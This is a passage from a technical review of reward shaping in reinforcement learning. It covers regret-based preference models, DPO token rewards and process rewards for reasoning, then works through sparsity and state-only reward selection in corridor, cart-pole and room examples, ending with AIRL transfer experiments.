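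Knox and colleagues tested how much harm the mistake does. They generated artificial preferences with the regret model and fitted g to them. One agent took the action with the highest g in each state, which is the right way to use an advantage function. Another treated g as a reward and planned ahead to maximize its sum.

The two agents would behave identically if the learned function had a maximum of exactly zero in every state, but the data don't guarantee this. The clips in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant to g at every step changes both sums equally and leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The constant can still change how a planning agent behaves. If g in the corridor is A* plus 0.2, entering the goal from cell 3 gives 0.2, but alternating between cells 3 and 2 forever has a discounted return of 1. The agent that plans ahead therefore avoids the goal, while the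 agent that takes the action with the highest immediate g still enters it.

The main test used 90 small gridworlds. In 60 of them the best policy eventually ends the episode, and in the other 30 it goes on forever. The researchers varied the number of preferences (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips (one or two steps) and whether the preferences contained noise, for a total of 1,080 runs. They found the largest sum of g the agent could collect on a loop back to the same state. A planning agent does best to loop forever if this sum is positive and to end the episode if it is negative. They used this bias toward looping or ending, together with the kind of task, to predict which agent would do better.

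Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of them the difference was as predicted. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. So the mistake was usually harmless, but when it affected performance, the cause was nearly always a bias for or against ending the episode. The designer had not asked for this bias, and Knox and colleagues could not say in advance which direction it would take.

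A partial remedy is to let clips continue past the end of an episode, with the agent staying in an absorbing state where the reward is always zero. Clips may then contain different numbers of ordinary steps, so comparing them provides information about the constant. In 30 gridworlds, this moved the largest g in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. Planning agents did poorly without the extra steps, while agents that chose the action with the highest immediate g were hardly affected.

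The researchers also tried subtracting the largest g in each state, which forces the maximum to zero. The two agents then performed equally well in all 90 gridworlds. But the researchers advise against this in practice, because it could change the optimal policies if people had in fact judged by total reward.

In 100 gridworlds, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also needed less experience with the learned function than with the true reward, and less still with the exact advantage. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why methods that assume partial return work so well even though the assumption describes people poorly. However, the regret model generated all the preferences in these experiments, so the results show what happens if people judge by regret, which the experiments did not test.

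### Whose advantage?

*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes people can judge an action by A*, which requires them to know or estimate how the environment works and what the best possible behavior would achieve. The paper proposes a model between partial return and regret that keeps a version of the Q-function but needs fewer assumptions.

People may also imagine an agent that makes mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) replaces A* with the advantage under the policy the person expects the agent to follow. In its study, participants chose between faster and more cautious driving in pairs of videos. Before choosing, one group watched the car drive well and another watched it drift across lanes and crash.

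After filtering and balancing the data, the researchers had 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious videos more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers given with very high confidence, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that had seen no video beforehand. The result is modest evidence that beliefs about an agent's skill affect preferences.

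If this model is right, two people who want the same outcome can still supply different rewards, because they expect the agent to follow different policies and each person's preferences reflect the value function of the policy they expect. Both rewards would belong to the same shaping class.

Having people imagine perfect behavior is not always best, either. Dandekar and colleagues trained agents on artificial preferences in a 7 × 7 grid with cliffs. When half of the agent's actions were random, preferences that assumed a perfect agent led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for preferences that assumed the correct amount of randomness. With 10% randomness, though, assuming a perfect agent worked better than assuming the correct amount.

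### Language models trained on preferences

Developers also use human preferences to fine-tune language models. They train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Knox and colleagues note that this procedure treats each turn of a conversation as a separate task. It maximizes the score of the current response and ignores later turns, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero.

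Choosing the response with the highest immediate score is hard to justify if the score is an ordinary reward, since a response can affect the rest of a conversation. It makes sense if the score is an optimal advantage, because the action with the highest immediate advantage is also the best in the long run. Knox and colleagues therefore interpret the reward models behind ChatGPT and similar systems as learned advantage functions. This interpretation requires no change to the software and can't be confirmed from its output. It rests on the evidence that people judge by regret.

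The same question arises within a single response. A language model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time, so each token can count as an action and the text so far as the state. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It nevertheless implies a reward for every token,

β log [π(token) / π_ref(token)],

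where π(token) is the probability that the trained model gives to the token, π_ref(token) is the probability under a reference model, usually the model before this training, and β sets the scale. If training raises a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5 and β is 0.1, the token's reward is about 0.07.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that for an optimal model this quantity equals r + V*(next state) − V*(current state), which is the original reward r shaped by V* with a discount factor of 1. They conclude that DPO always fits an optimal advantage function for some reward. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the same connection by showing that its token-level model of preferences is equivalent to the regret model.

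The V* in this result differs slightly from the one in the corridor because training penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. This makes V* a softened maximum over actions, β log Σ exp(Q*/β), so even the best token usually has a nonzero reward. A token's reward is exactly zero only where the trained and reference models give it the same probability, so the reward is sparse only if training has left most tokens' probabilities unchanged.

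Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent every reward consistent with the standard model of preferences, up to shaping, so it loses no generality by choosing this member of the class. But this also means that the preferences are no evidence for this member over the others. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that partial return and regret predict the same choices when two clips start in the same state, end in terminal states and involve no chance. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet all these conditions. Over a complete response, shaping changes the total only by −Φ(prompt), which is the same for both responses and cancels in the comparison. The form of the token rewards therefore comes from the method and is not evidence of which member of the shaping class people had in mind.

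These rewards can still be useful. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary and the position. The token rewards changed at the altered words and hardly anywhere else, even though the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. This is a single example, and they call for larger studies. More recently, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses token rewards as a dense substitute for a trained reward model's score, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training a DPO model, then using it for dense rewards in further reinforcement learning.

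### Rewards for steps of reasoning

The simplest reward for a language model solving a mathematics problem is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else. Process rewards also score the intermediate steps. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward for a step as how much the step changes the probability of reaching a correct answer. This probability is estimated by having a second model, the prover, complete the solution many times from the point before the step and from the point after it. The process reward is the prover's advantage function or, equivalently, the final-answer reward shaped by the prover's value function.

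The rewards depend heavily on the choice of prover. A very capable prover can recover from almost any step, so its chance of success barely changes and most rewards are close to zero. Likewise, in the corridor without discounting, V* is 1 in every cell, so all the rewards are zero. A very weak prover fails from nearly everywhere and gives little information about the early steps. The most useful provers succeed after some steps and fail after others, like the corridor policy that reaches the goal only from cells 2 and 3. Setlur and colleagues found that a prover could help even if it was weaker than the model being trained.

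Adding these process rewards to the final-answer reward raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by more than 6 percentage points. Training also needed one-fifth to one-sixth as many samples as with the final-answer reward alone. Earlier automatic process rewards had improved results by only 1% or 2%.

This gain does not come from shaping alone, because Setlur and colleagues credit each step with its own process reward but not with those of later steps. If they included the later rewards, nearly all the terms would cancel, and the average update would point in the same direction as with the final-answer reward. Leaving them out gives the model new guidance, but the shaping theorem then no longer guarantees the same optimal policy. The prover's judgment of a step therefore has to agree well enough with the step's real usefulness to the model being trained.

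Papers from 2026 mostly treat shaping by a value function as an ideal that they can only approximate. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model to write proofs that the program Lean can check. It describes a potential that rises while the proof is valid and collapses at the first error. Since the true value function is unknown, the paper uses this potential as a model of a good signal and claims no formal guarantee. With the exact optimal value function V*, valid optimal steps would get a reward of zero, so a signal that is positive for valid steps looks more like the advantage over an imperfect prover.

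*Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee requires a fixed potential and no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that the guarantee survives such changes. The two statements are compatible because the guarantee depends on cancellation. Each step must subtract the same number that the previous step added for the same state. A changing potential can meet this condition, but not if the program recalculates the number between the two steps.

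Some recent process rewards deliberately change the objective. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a potential to reward progress in reasoning, with a length-dependent discount factor to discourage long-winded solutions. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) adds process rewards so that training can distinguish between attempts with the same final outcome. Pure undiscounted shaping would give two such attempts at the same prompt equal totals, because it adds only −Φ(prompt) to each. If their totals differ, the process rewards reward some ways of reaching the answer more than others, and the new reward is outside the original shaping class.

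## Four tasks worked through: which reward sparsity selects

A designer who wants an agent to reach a goal quickly can reward it for arriving or penalize it for every move. These two reward functions are nonzero on different transitions, but shaping can often turn one into the other. Whether the sparsest version is the one the designer wrote depends on the task, and for small tasks the answer can be calculated exactly. In the calculations below, every transition has a weight of 1 unless the weights come from a sample of behavior.

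### A reward for reaching the goal

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the designer's goal reward has a count of 1 and the advantage-like reward has a count of 4.

The designer's reward is also the only member of its class with just one nonzero reward. No member is zero everywhere, because all its advantages would then be zero, while the designer's reward has nonzero advantages and shaping can't change them. The corridor's four loops help rule out any other member with a single nonzero reward. One loop is hitting the wall, and the other three are going back and forth between cells 0 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 3. The designer's reward is zero on every transition in these loops. If a loop's transitions all remain zero after shaping, the zero-reward equation gives every cell in the loop a potential of 0.

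If the single nonzero reward is on the step into the goal, all four loops have zero reward, so every potential is 0 and the reward is the designer's. If the step into the goal instead has zero reward, cell 3 has a potential of 1, so the loop between cells 2 and 3 must contain the nonzero reward. The other three loops then have zero reward, so cell 2 has a potential of 0. But moving right from cell 2 then gives 0.9 and moving left from cell 3 gives −1, so there are two nonzero rewards rather than one.

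That failed attempt is the closest competitor. It rewards the agent for arriving next to the goal instead of for entering it, and penalizes the agent for backing away.

L1 prefers the advantage-like reward here, since its total size is 0.588 rather than 1. With n cells before the goal, the penalty at the wall and those for moving left add up to

(1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − γ²)(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻²) = 1 + γ − 2γⁿ.

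This total rises from 0.943 at n = 7 to 1.039 at n = 8, so minimizing L1 recovers the designer's reward only when there are at least eight cells. The total penalty never exceeds 1.9, however long the corridor, because cells far from the goal have little value. Jenner and Gleave found that minimizing L1 left the goal reward largely unchanged in a much larger space, a 10 × 10 grid with a reward in one corner.

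### A cost for every move

Designers often penalize each move instead of rewarding the goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a maze robot that receives −1 for every time step before it escapes. Klassen reports that Ng and colleagues used −1 per step, without discounting, in their gridworld experiments.

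If every move in the corridor, including the last, has a reward of −1 and γ is 1, the minimum number of nonzero rewards under the cycle bound is four, compared with eight for the designer's reward.

Eight members reach this minimum, with a count of 4. Hitting the wall always gives −1, since it starts and ends in the same cell. For two neighboring cells, let x be the potential of the right one minus the potential of the left one. Moving right gives −1 + x and moving left gives −1 − x. One of the two is zero only if x is 1 or −1, and the other is then −2. The step into the goal gives zero if cell 3 has a potential of −1. There are eight such members because each of the three pairs of neighbors allows two choices of x.

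The designer's reward is not among them. The table compares it with two of the eight and with a version that makes only the last move free.

| Reward | Right, between cells | Left | Wall | Into the goal | Count | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Last move free | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Advantage-like | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
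| Charge for moving forward | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 13 |

The reward in the last row would mislead almost any reader. It penalizes the agent for moving toward the goal but not for moving away, yet the best policy is still to walk straight to the goal, because after any retreat the agent is penalized again for covering the same ground. By count, this reward is exactly as sparse as the advantage-like one. The number of ties also grows with the corridor's length. A corridor with n cells before the goal has 2ⁿ⁻¹ sparsest rewards, or 512 for ten cells.

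Minimizing L1 does not break the tie. The two rewards for a pair of neighbors have a total size of 2 for any x between −1 and 1, so infinitely many rewards reach the minimum total of 7, including all eight of the sparsest and the version with a reward of 0 on the last move. The squares for a pair add up to 2 + 2x², which is smallest at x = 0, so L2 selects a single reward, with −1 on every move except the last. This reward has one of the highest counts in the table, but it is the closest to what the designer wrote. It is also the textbook's maze reward, if the escaping move has a reward of 0.

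A sample of behavior can also break the tie. An agent that starts in cell 0 and reaches the goal must make one more rightward move than leftward move between each pair of neighboring cells. Rightward moves therefore have more weight than leftward moves in any sample of such runs that includes every transition, so putting each −2 on the leftward move gives a smaller count and a smaller L1 norm. Both measures then select the advantage-like reward, and still not the designer's.

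These undiscounted rewards remain equivalent even though the agent can wander forever. A loop has the same negative total under each of them, so the total reward falls without bound if the agent keeps wandering. The designer's reward at γ = 1 satisfies Grześ's assumption that the agent can reach a goal state from anywhere, receives no further reward after reaching it, and receives negative rewards in all other states.

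### The same cost with discounting

With γ = 0.9, the step cost is equivalent to a single bonus of 9 at the goal, as the zero-reward equations showed. Its equivalence class is therefore the goal reward's class multiplied by nine, so the earlier proof applies and the bonus is the only reward with a count of 1. Choosing the sparsest reward would return a goal reward whether the designer wrote a cost for every move or a reward at the goal.

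Ranking by total size (the L1 norm) reverses part of this order. The total is 9 for the bonus, 8 for the designer's step cost and 9 × 0.588 = 5.29 for the advantage-like reward, so the bonus, which is the sparsest of the three by count, is the least sparse by L1.

The two measures also behave differently as γ approaches 1. The bonus, γ/(1 − γ), grows without limit while its count stays at 1, but the minimum count jumps to 4 at γ = 1. The total size of the advantage-like reward changes smoothly, from 5.29 at γ = 0.9 to 6.81 at γ = 0.99 and 7 at γ = 1.

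In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) compared a goal reward of 1 with a penalty of 1 per step on a chain of 60 states at γ = 0.95. Their goal carries no penalty, so shaping turns the step penalty into a goal reward of 1/(1 − γ) = 20. Every advantage should then be 20 times as large under the step penalty. They report an action gap, the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best, of about 0.0024 for the goal reward and 0.0485 for the step penalty, which matches the predicted ratio up to rounding.

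They also tried a reward that combined the two, with 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. Its gap was 0.0509, the sum of the other two gaps, as it should be when the advantages are proportional. The rewards have the same optimal policy, but Q-learning learned faster with the step penalty than with the goal reward.

Changing γ to obtain a sparser reward can change which policy is best. Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study robots that can fall into traps, such as staircases. They show that minimizing an undiscounted step cost guarantees a plan that is certain to reach the goal, if such a plan exists. Neither a discounted step cost nor a discounted goal reward gives this guarantee.

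For example, suppose each move carries a penalty of 1, and one route reaches the goal for certain in 20 moves. Another reaches it in a single move with probability one half, but otherwise drops the robot into a trap where the move penalty continues forever. Without discounting, the safe route has a return of −20 and the risky one has an expected return of negative infinity. With γ = 0.9, the risky route ranks higher, at −5.5 compared with −8.78 for the safe one. The equivalent reward, a bonus of 9 at the goal, gives the same discounted ranking, with 4.5 for the risky route and 1.22 for the safe one.

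The ranking changes back once γ is above about 0.964. This fits a theorem in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) about tasks with a limited number of steps and a reward only for success. In these tasks, when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy first maximizes the probability of success and uses the length of the successful path only to break ties.

There is also a case for taking the step cost literally. In planning, a cost usually measures something physical, such as time or energy. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* that designers should define and optimize this true cost instead of adding arbitrary parameters such as the discount factor. For a designer who follows that advice, −1 per move means one unit of time. None of the eight sparsest rewards has this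 meaning, nor does a bonus of 9.

### Balancing a pole

Two designers wrote different rewards for the cart-pole task, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep the pole standing on it from falling. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page documents the version in Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test environments. By default, the agent receives +1 for every step, including the one on which it fails. An optional setting, which matches Sutton and Barto's original implementation, gives −1 on the failing step and 0 on all others.

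Let γ be 0.99, and give every state in which the episode is still running a potential of 100. An ordinary step under the default reward becomes

1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0,

and the failing step, after which the potential is zero, becomes

1 + 0 − 100 = −99.

This is the optional reward multiplied by 99, so the two rewards differ only by shaping and scale and have the same optimal policies.

The step penalty in the corridor became a goal bonus in the same way. With discounting, a constant potential removes any constant reward c per step and leaves a single reward of −γc/(1 − γ) at the end of the episode. A task that never ends has no last step, so this final reward never occurs. The textbook chapter describes a version of pole balancing in which the pole returns to vertical after each failure and the agent continues. There, a potential of 100 in every state subtracts 1 from every reward, so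 a reward of 1 for each step without a failure and a reward of −1 for each failure belong to the same class, with no rescaling.

The failure penalty is far sparser by count, since it is nonzero only on transitions that end in failure, while the default reward is nonzero on every transition. Selecting the sparser reward would therefore recover Sutton and Barto's reward and miss Gymnasium's default. Any rule that picks one reward for the whole class, up to scale, must be wrong about one of the two. Yet the designers seem to have wanted the same thing. Farama's page explains the default by the goal of keeping the pole upright for as long as possible, and the failure penalty serves that goal too.

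L1 depends on which agent's behavior is sampled. The comparison has to use a failure penalty of 99, because a penalty of 1 is equivalent to the default reward only after rescaling. If an agent fails once every 20 steps, the penalty averages 99/20 = 4.95 per step in absolute value, compared with 1 for the default. If it fails once every 400 steps, the average falls to about 0.25. The penalty has the smaller total only if failures are rarer than one in 99 steps, so the ranking of the two rewards can reverse between a beginner's sample and an expert's.

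The equivalence also depends on how the software treats time limits. Gymnasium stops an episode after 500 steps even if the pole is still up. If this counts as an ending, the potential must be zero there, as Grześ requires, and shaping turns the last +1 of a successful run into −99, whereas the failure penalty gives 0 on that step. An agent that drops the pole on step 500 therefore scores the same as one that never drops it under the default reward, but worse under the failure penalty. The difference is small, because discounting shrinks a penalty of 99 on the last step to about 0.66 at the start.

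Software can avoid the problem by treating the time limit as an interruption. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes how to do this in Q-learning. The target for the Q-value is the reward alone after a real ending, but after a time limit it also includes the discounted value of the next state, as if the run had continued. The last state therefore keeps its potential of 100, and the two rewards stay equivalent. According to the same page, much tutorial code gets this distinction wrong.

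### A room with one door

In the corridor, only one transition leads into the goal. In this task, the goal is at the center of a 5 × 5 room, so the agent can enter it from four sides. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can try to move in four directions from every cell, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. The agent starts outside the room, and a single door leads to one cell at the room's edge.

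The designer's reward has four nonzero transitions. Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is 1 in the room's 24 non-goal cells and 0 everywhere else, including the goal. Entering the goal then gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and every other move within the room also gives 0. The only nonzero rewards are +1 for entering through the door and −1 for leaving through it. This shaping reduces the number of nonzero transitions from 4 to 2 and the sum of their absolute values from 4 to 2.

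The shaped reward looks like a bonus for reaching a subgoal, which the textbook chapter advises against. In its example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose. The penalty for leaving prevents one form of this problem, because an agent gains nothing by repeatedly entering and leaving.

A bonus without this balancing penalty is riskier. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time milestone bonus avoids repeated collection but can still change which runs the agent prefers. Suppose a different goal outside the room gave a reward of 1.5. With a one-time bonus of 1 at the door, the agent would step in and out before going to collect the 1.5. With the shaped reward, the penalty for stepping out would cancel the bonus for stepping in.

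The doorway reward is still not the sparsest member of its class. If the cells outside also have a potential of 1, every reward becomes zero, as in the undiscounted corridor. The shaping theorem allows this because it assumes that every run ends. Here a run can end only at the goal, so every policy would earn exactly 1. In a textbook exercise, a robot gets +1 for escaping a maze, without discounting, and shows no improvement because it earns the same reward however long it takes to escape.

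A second kind of ending removes the all-zero solution. Suppose the door leads to an identical room whose center also ends the episode but pays nothing. If all cells have the same potential, all four moves into at least one of the centers have nonzero reward. Otherwise, some pair of neighboring cells has different potentials, and moves between them have nonzero reward in both directions. At least two rewards are therefore nonzero. If only two are, the potential changes across just one link. That link must be the door, because it is the only one whose removal would split the cells into two groups. The doorway reward is therefore the unique sparsest member of the class.

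It also changes what counts as good behavior. An agent that walks through the door and then idles there forever collects 1, the same as an agent that goes on to the goal, whereas the designer's reward would give the idle agent nothing. The theorem's premise does not hold because nothing in the room forces a run to end. Idling also has no penalty here, unlike in the corridor with a step penalty, where each move an idle agent wasted reduced its reward.

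A time limit can repair this if the potential is zero wherever the run stops. An agent still idling in the room when time runs out then receives 0 − 1 = −1 on its last step, which cancels the reward it collected at the door. Grześ describes the zero potential as neutralizing what the agent has built up. But the reward is then nonzero in two places, at the door and, as a penalty, in the room at the deadline.

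Discounting raises the doorway version's count of nonzero rewards to 93, compared with the designer's 4. With γ = 0.99 and the same potential, every move within the room that does not enter the goal gives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The room's 24 cells have 96 transitions, of which four enter the goal and one leaves by the door, so 91 carry this penalty. The other two nonzero rewards are at the door, 0.99 on the way in and −1 on the way out.

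No other member of the class matches the designer's count at any γ below 1. Removing the reward from one entrance to the goal requires a potential of 1 in the cell beside it. That cell has three other neighbors, and with discounting, moving to any of them and back must then include at least one nonzero reward, so removing one nonzero reward adds at least three. If all four entrances keep their rewards, matching the designer's count requires every other reward to be zero, which forces every potential to be 0.

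By total size, however, the doorway version is still ahead:

91 × 0.01 + 0.99 + 1 = 2.90, compared with 4.

It remains sparser than the designer's reward as long as γ is above 88/90, or about 0.978. Setting the potential of each cell in the room to its optimal value instead of 1 lowers the total slightly further, to 2.87 if the door is in the middle of a wall.

Adding empty cells outside the room can also change which of these rewards has the smaller L1 total, even though those cells have nothing to do with the goal. With a single room and no other ending, extending the potential of 1 to the outside cells removes the two large rewards at the door but adds a penalty of 0.01 to every move outside. If there are N cells outside, with four moves each, the total is 0.92 + 0.04N, which is below 2.90 when N is less than 50.

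### Where shaping can move the reward

In all four tasks, shaping moves reward away from the transitions where the designer put it, and the number of nonzero rewards falls only if fewer transitions can carry the reward elsewhere. This is impossible for a goal with one entrance but possible for a goal with four entrances behind a narrow door, at least without discounting. If the door between the two rooms were two cells wide, moving the reward there would leave four nonzero rewards, the same number as in the designer's version. If the door were three cells wide, there would be six, and the designer's reward would be sparser.

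Discounting prevents most such moves, because the potential must be zero in every state on a loop without reward. They remain possible in parts of the task where the agent cannot go in circles. Suppose the pole has tipped so far that either push makes it fail on the next step. Starting from the penalty of 99 for failure, a potential of −99 in that state makes the reward for both failing steps zero and puts a penalty of 98.01 on each transition into the state. The agent is now penalized for losing its last chance to recover instead of for failing. Whether this version has a lower count depends on how many transitions lead into such states. With a constant reward on every step, by contrast, shaping can gather the reward at the end of the episode only because of discounting.

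The choice of measure matters even when the task and γ stay the same. Jenner and Gleave also tried a smoothness measure, which adds up the differences between the rewards of consecutive transitions. These differences are zero for a constant reward, so minimizing the measure recovers the corridor's step penalty exactly, with or without discounting. It also recovers Gymnasium's default cart-pole reward, but it would turn Sutton and Barto's penalty of 1 for failing into a reward of 1/99 for every step.

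*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the reward function that explains a policy while changing as few times as possible between time steps. Every reward in the corridor tables stays the same throughout an episode, so by this measure of sparsity they all tie at zero changes.

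## Requiring the reward to depend only on states or goals

Sparsity limits how many transitions have a reward, but not which ones. In the four tasks it could therefore select a bonus at a door or a charge for moving toward the goal. Another way to choose from a shaping class is to require a reward that describes good and bad outcomes and ignores the moves that lead to them. This rule has three grades, from loosest to strictest:

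- A state-only reward depends on a single state and not on the action. Usually this is the state the agent is in, though some designers use the state it enters.
- A terminal-only reward is zero until the episode ends and then depends only on the terminal state.
- A single-goal reward is nonzero for just one terminal state.

The advantage-like reward fails even the loosest version of this requirement, because it gives different rewards to good and bad actions in the same state. The doorway bonus fails too, since an agent standing outside the door gets 1 for walking through it and 0 for walking away.

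### Why a state-only form leaves almost no choice

Suppose two rewards r and r′ belong to the same shaping class and both depend only on the current state. Then

r′(s) − r(s) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every state s′ that can follow s. The left side does not depend on s′, so Φ must have the same value at every state that can follow s.

In the corridor, the agent can go from cell 0 to cell 0 or cell 1, so Φ(0) = Φ(1). Cell 1 leads to cells 0 and 2, so Φ(0) = Φ(2). Likewise, cell 2 gives Φ(1) = Φ(3), and cell 3 gives Φ(2) = Φ(4). All five potentials are therefore equal, and only their shared value can still be chosen.

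The wall is essential here. If moving left from cell 0 also took the agent to cell 1, every move would switch between even and odd cells, and no equation would connect the two groups. Adding 0.9 to the reward in cells 0 and 2 and subtracting 1 in cells 1 and 3 would then leave the best behavior unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the general case, in which one group of states leads only to a second group that can be reached only from the first. Similarly, no equation restricts the potential of a starting state to which the agent never returns, so its reward can be anything.

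### What the remaining constant means

A potential of k in every state, including the end state, adds (γ − 1)k to the reward of every step. Suppose each move in the corridor has a reward of −1, the agent can rest at the goal forever for a reward of 0 per step, and γ = 0.9. A potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to every reward, so each move earns 0 and each step of rest at the goal earns 1.

| Constant added | Reward per step in cells 0 to 3 | Reward per step at the goal | Natural reading |
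|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | Delay is bad |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Delay is bad and being finished is good |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Being finished is good |

In the last row, the rewards after arrival, discounted to the moment the agent enters the goal, add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, the same as the bonus selected for sparsity. All three reward functions depend only on states and lead to the same behavior, so requiring a state-only reward doesn't determine whether the designer disliked delay or valued the goal.

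The shift is harmless only because every run continues forever and so gains the same total of 10. If the software ends the run at the goal, the agent never receives the rewards for staying there. Adding 1 to the reward for each move then raises it from −1 to 0, so the agent has no reason to finish. Adding 2 raises it to 1, so the agent does better by never finishing. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) accepts constant shifts only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled.

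Requiring the end state to have zero reward removes the constant, but the form of the reward then depends on this convention. The corridor's goal reward of 1 is not a function of the current state, because in cell 3 moving right gives 1 and moving left gives 0. A potential of 10/9 in cells 0 to 3 turns it into a penalty of 1/9 for every move, including the last. This is the only equivalent reward that depends only on the current state and is zero in the end state. The state-only rule therefore turns a goal bonus into a step penalty, whereas choosing the sparsest reward did the reverse.

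If the reward must depend only on the state the agent enters, both the goal bonus and the cost per move qualify. Shaping a goal bonus of 9 with a potential of k in cells 0 to 3 gives a reward of −0.1k for entering an ordinary cell and 9 − k for entering the goal. This is the original bonus when k is 0, a cost of 1 per move when k is 10, and a mixture of the two for values in between.

The terminal-only rule removes this freedom in the discounted corridor, because only k = 0 gives ordinary moves zero reward. Without discounting, a constant potential no longer affects ordinary moves, so the ambiguity returns. In the task with two rooms, the designer assigns a reward of 1 for reaching one center and 0 for reaching the other. A potential of 1 in every cell changes these rewards to 0 and −1. If every run must end at one of the centers, the two reward functions are equivalent, and each is nonzero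 for a single terminal state, but the first describes a center to reach and the second describes the other center as one to avoid. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the same ambiguity with an agent that moves from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

### Learning a state-only reward from an expert

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the state-only restriction into a method for learning rewards from demonstrations. The method, known as AIRL, trains a classifier and a policy in turn:

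1. The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. It estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes that action.
2. The learner trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s). This pushes it toward steps that look like the expert's.
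3. The two repeat this until the classifier can do no better than chance. D is then one half, so f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability.

If the expert follows the exponential choice model from earlier, that logarithm is the softened optimal advantage, so an unrestricted f is an advantage-like reward. Fu and colleagues call this reward heavily entangled because it depends on which actions were best in the training environment.

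To separate the reward from the advantage, they write f as

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward and h is a learned potential. If the true reward r is state-only and the environment is deterministic, the advantage is r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which has the same form. By the earlier argument about successor states, h then equals V* plus a constant, and g equals r plus a constant. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that if h is V* + c, then g is r + (1 − γ)c. At γ = 0.9, a c of 10 adds 1 to every reward, which is the shift in the last row of the table.

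The theorem needs a condition that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other, as in the corridor with its wall.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward that produces the right policy under all possible dynamics must depend only on the state. Their proof uses a task in which action a leads from S to A and action b leads from S to B. Leaving A gives a reward of 1 and leaving B gives a reward of -1. Shaping can move these rewards onto the actions a and b. If someone then swaps where the actions lead, an agent trained on the shaped reward still chooses a and ends up in B.

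This example works because the shaped reward is in action form. In transition form, the agent would be rewarded for moving from S to A, whichever action caused the move, and would choose correctly after the swap. The shaping theorem guarantees this for any dynamics, so the converse is false for rewards that may depend on the next state.

### Transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tried random tasks with 16 states and 4 actions, in which every action taken in state 0 had a reward of 1. AIRL recovered this reward, up to a constant, when g depended only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead. They then changed the transition probabilities and trained new policies on each reward. Policies trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the other reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

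In a continuous maze, the agent had to go left around a wall during training and right during testing. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. The other learned rewards encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant," which learned to run forward. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. When trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the robot turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs. It averaged a score of 130.3 over five runs, compared with 315.5 when trained on the true reward. A policy that another method, GAIL, copied from the expert scored −58.8 and did not move forward.

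Restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself. An earlier method that classifies whole runs instead of single steps scored −43.4 with a state-only reward and −44.8 without the restriction. That method had also learned poorly in the original task.

The restriction can also make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the expert scored 1,811.2. AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with a state-only one.

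### Criticism and repair of the theorem

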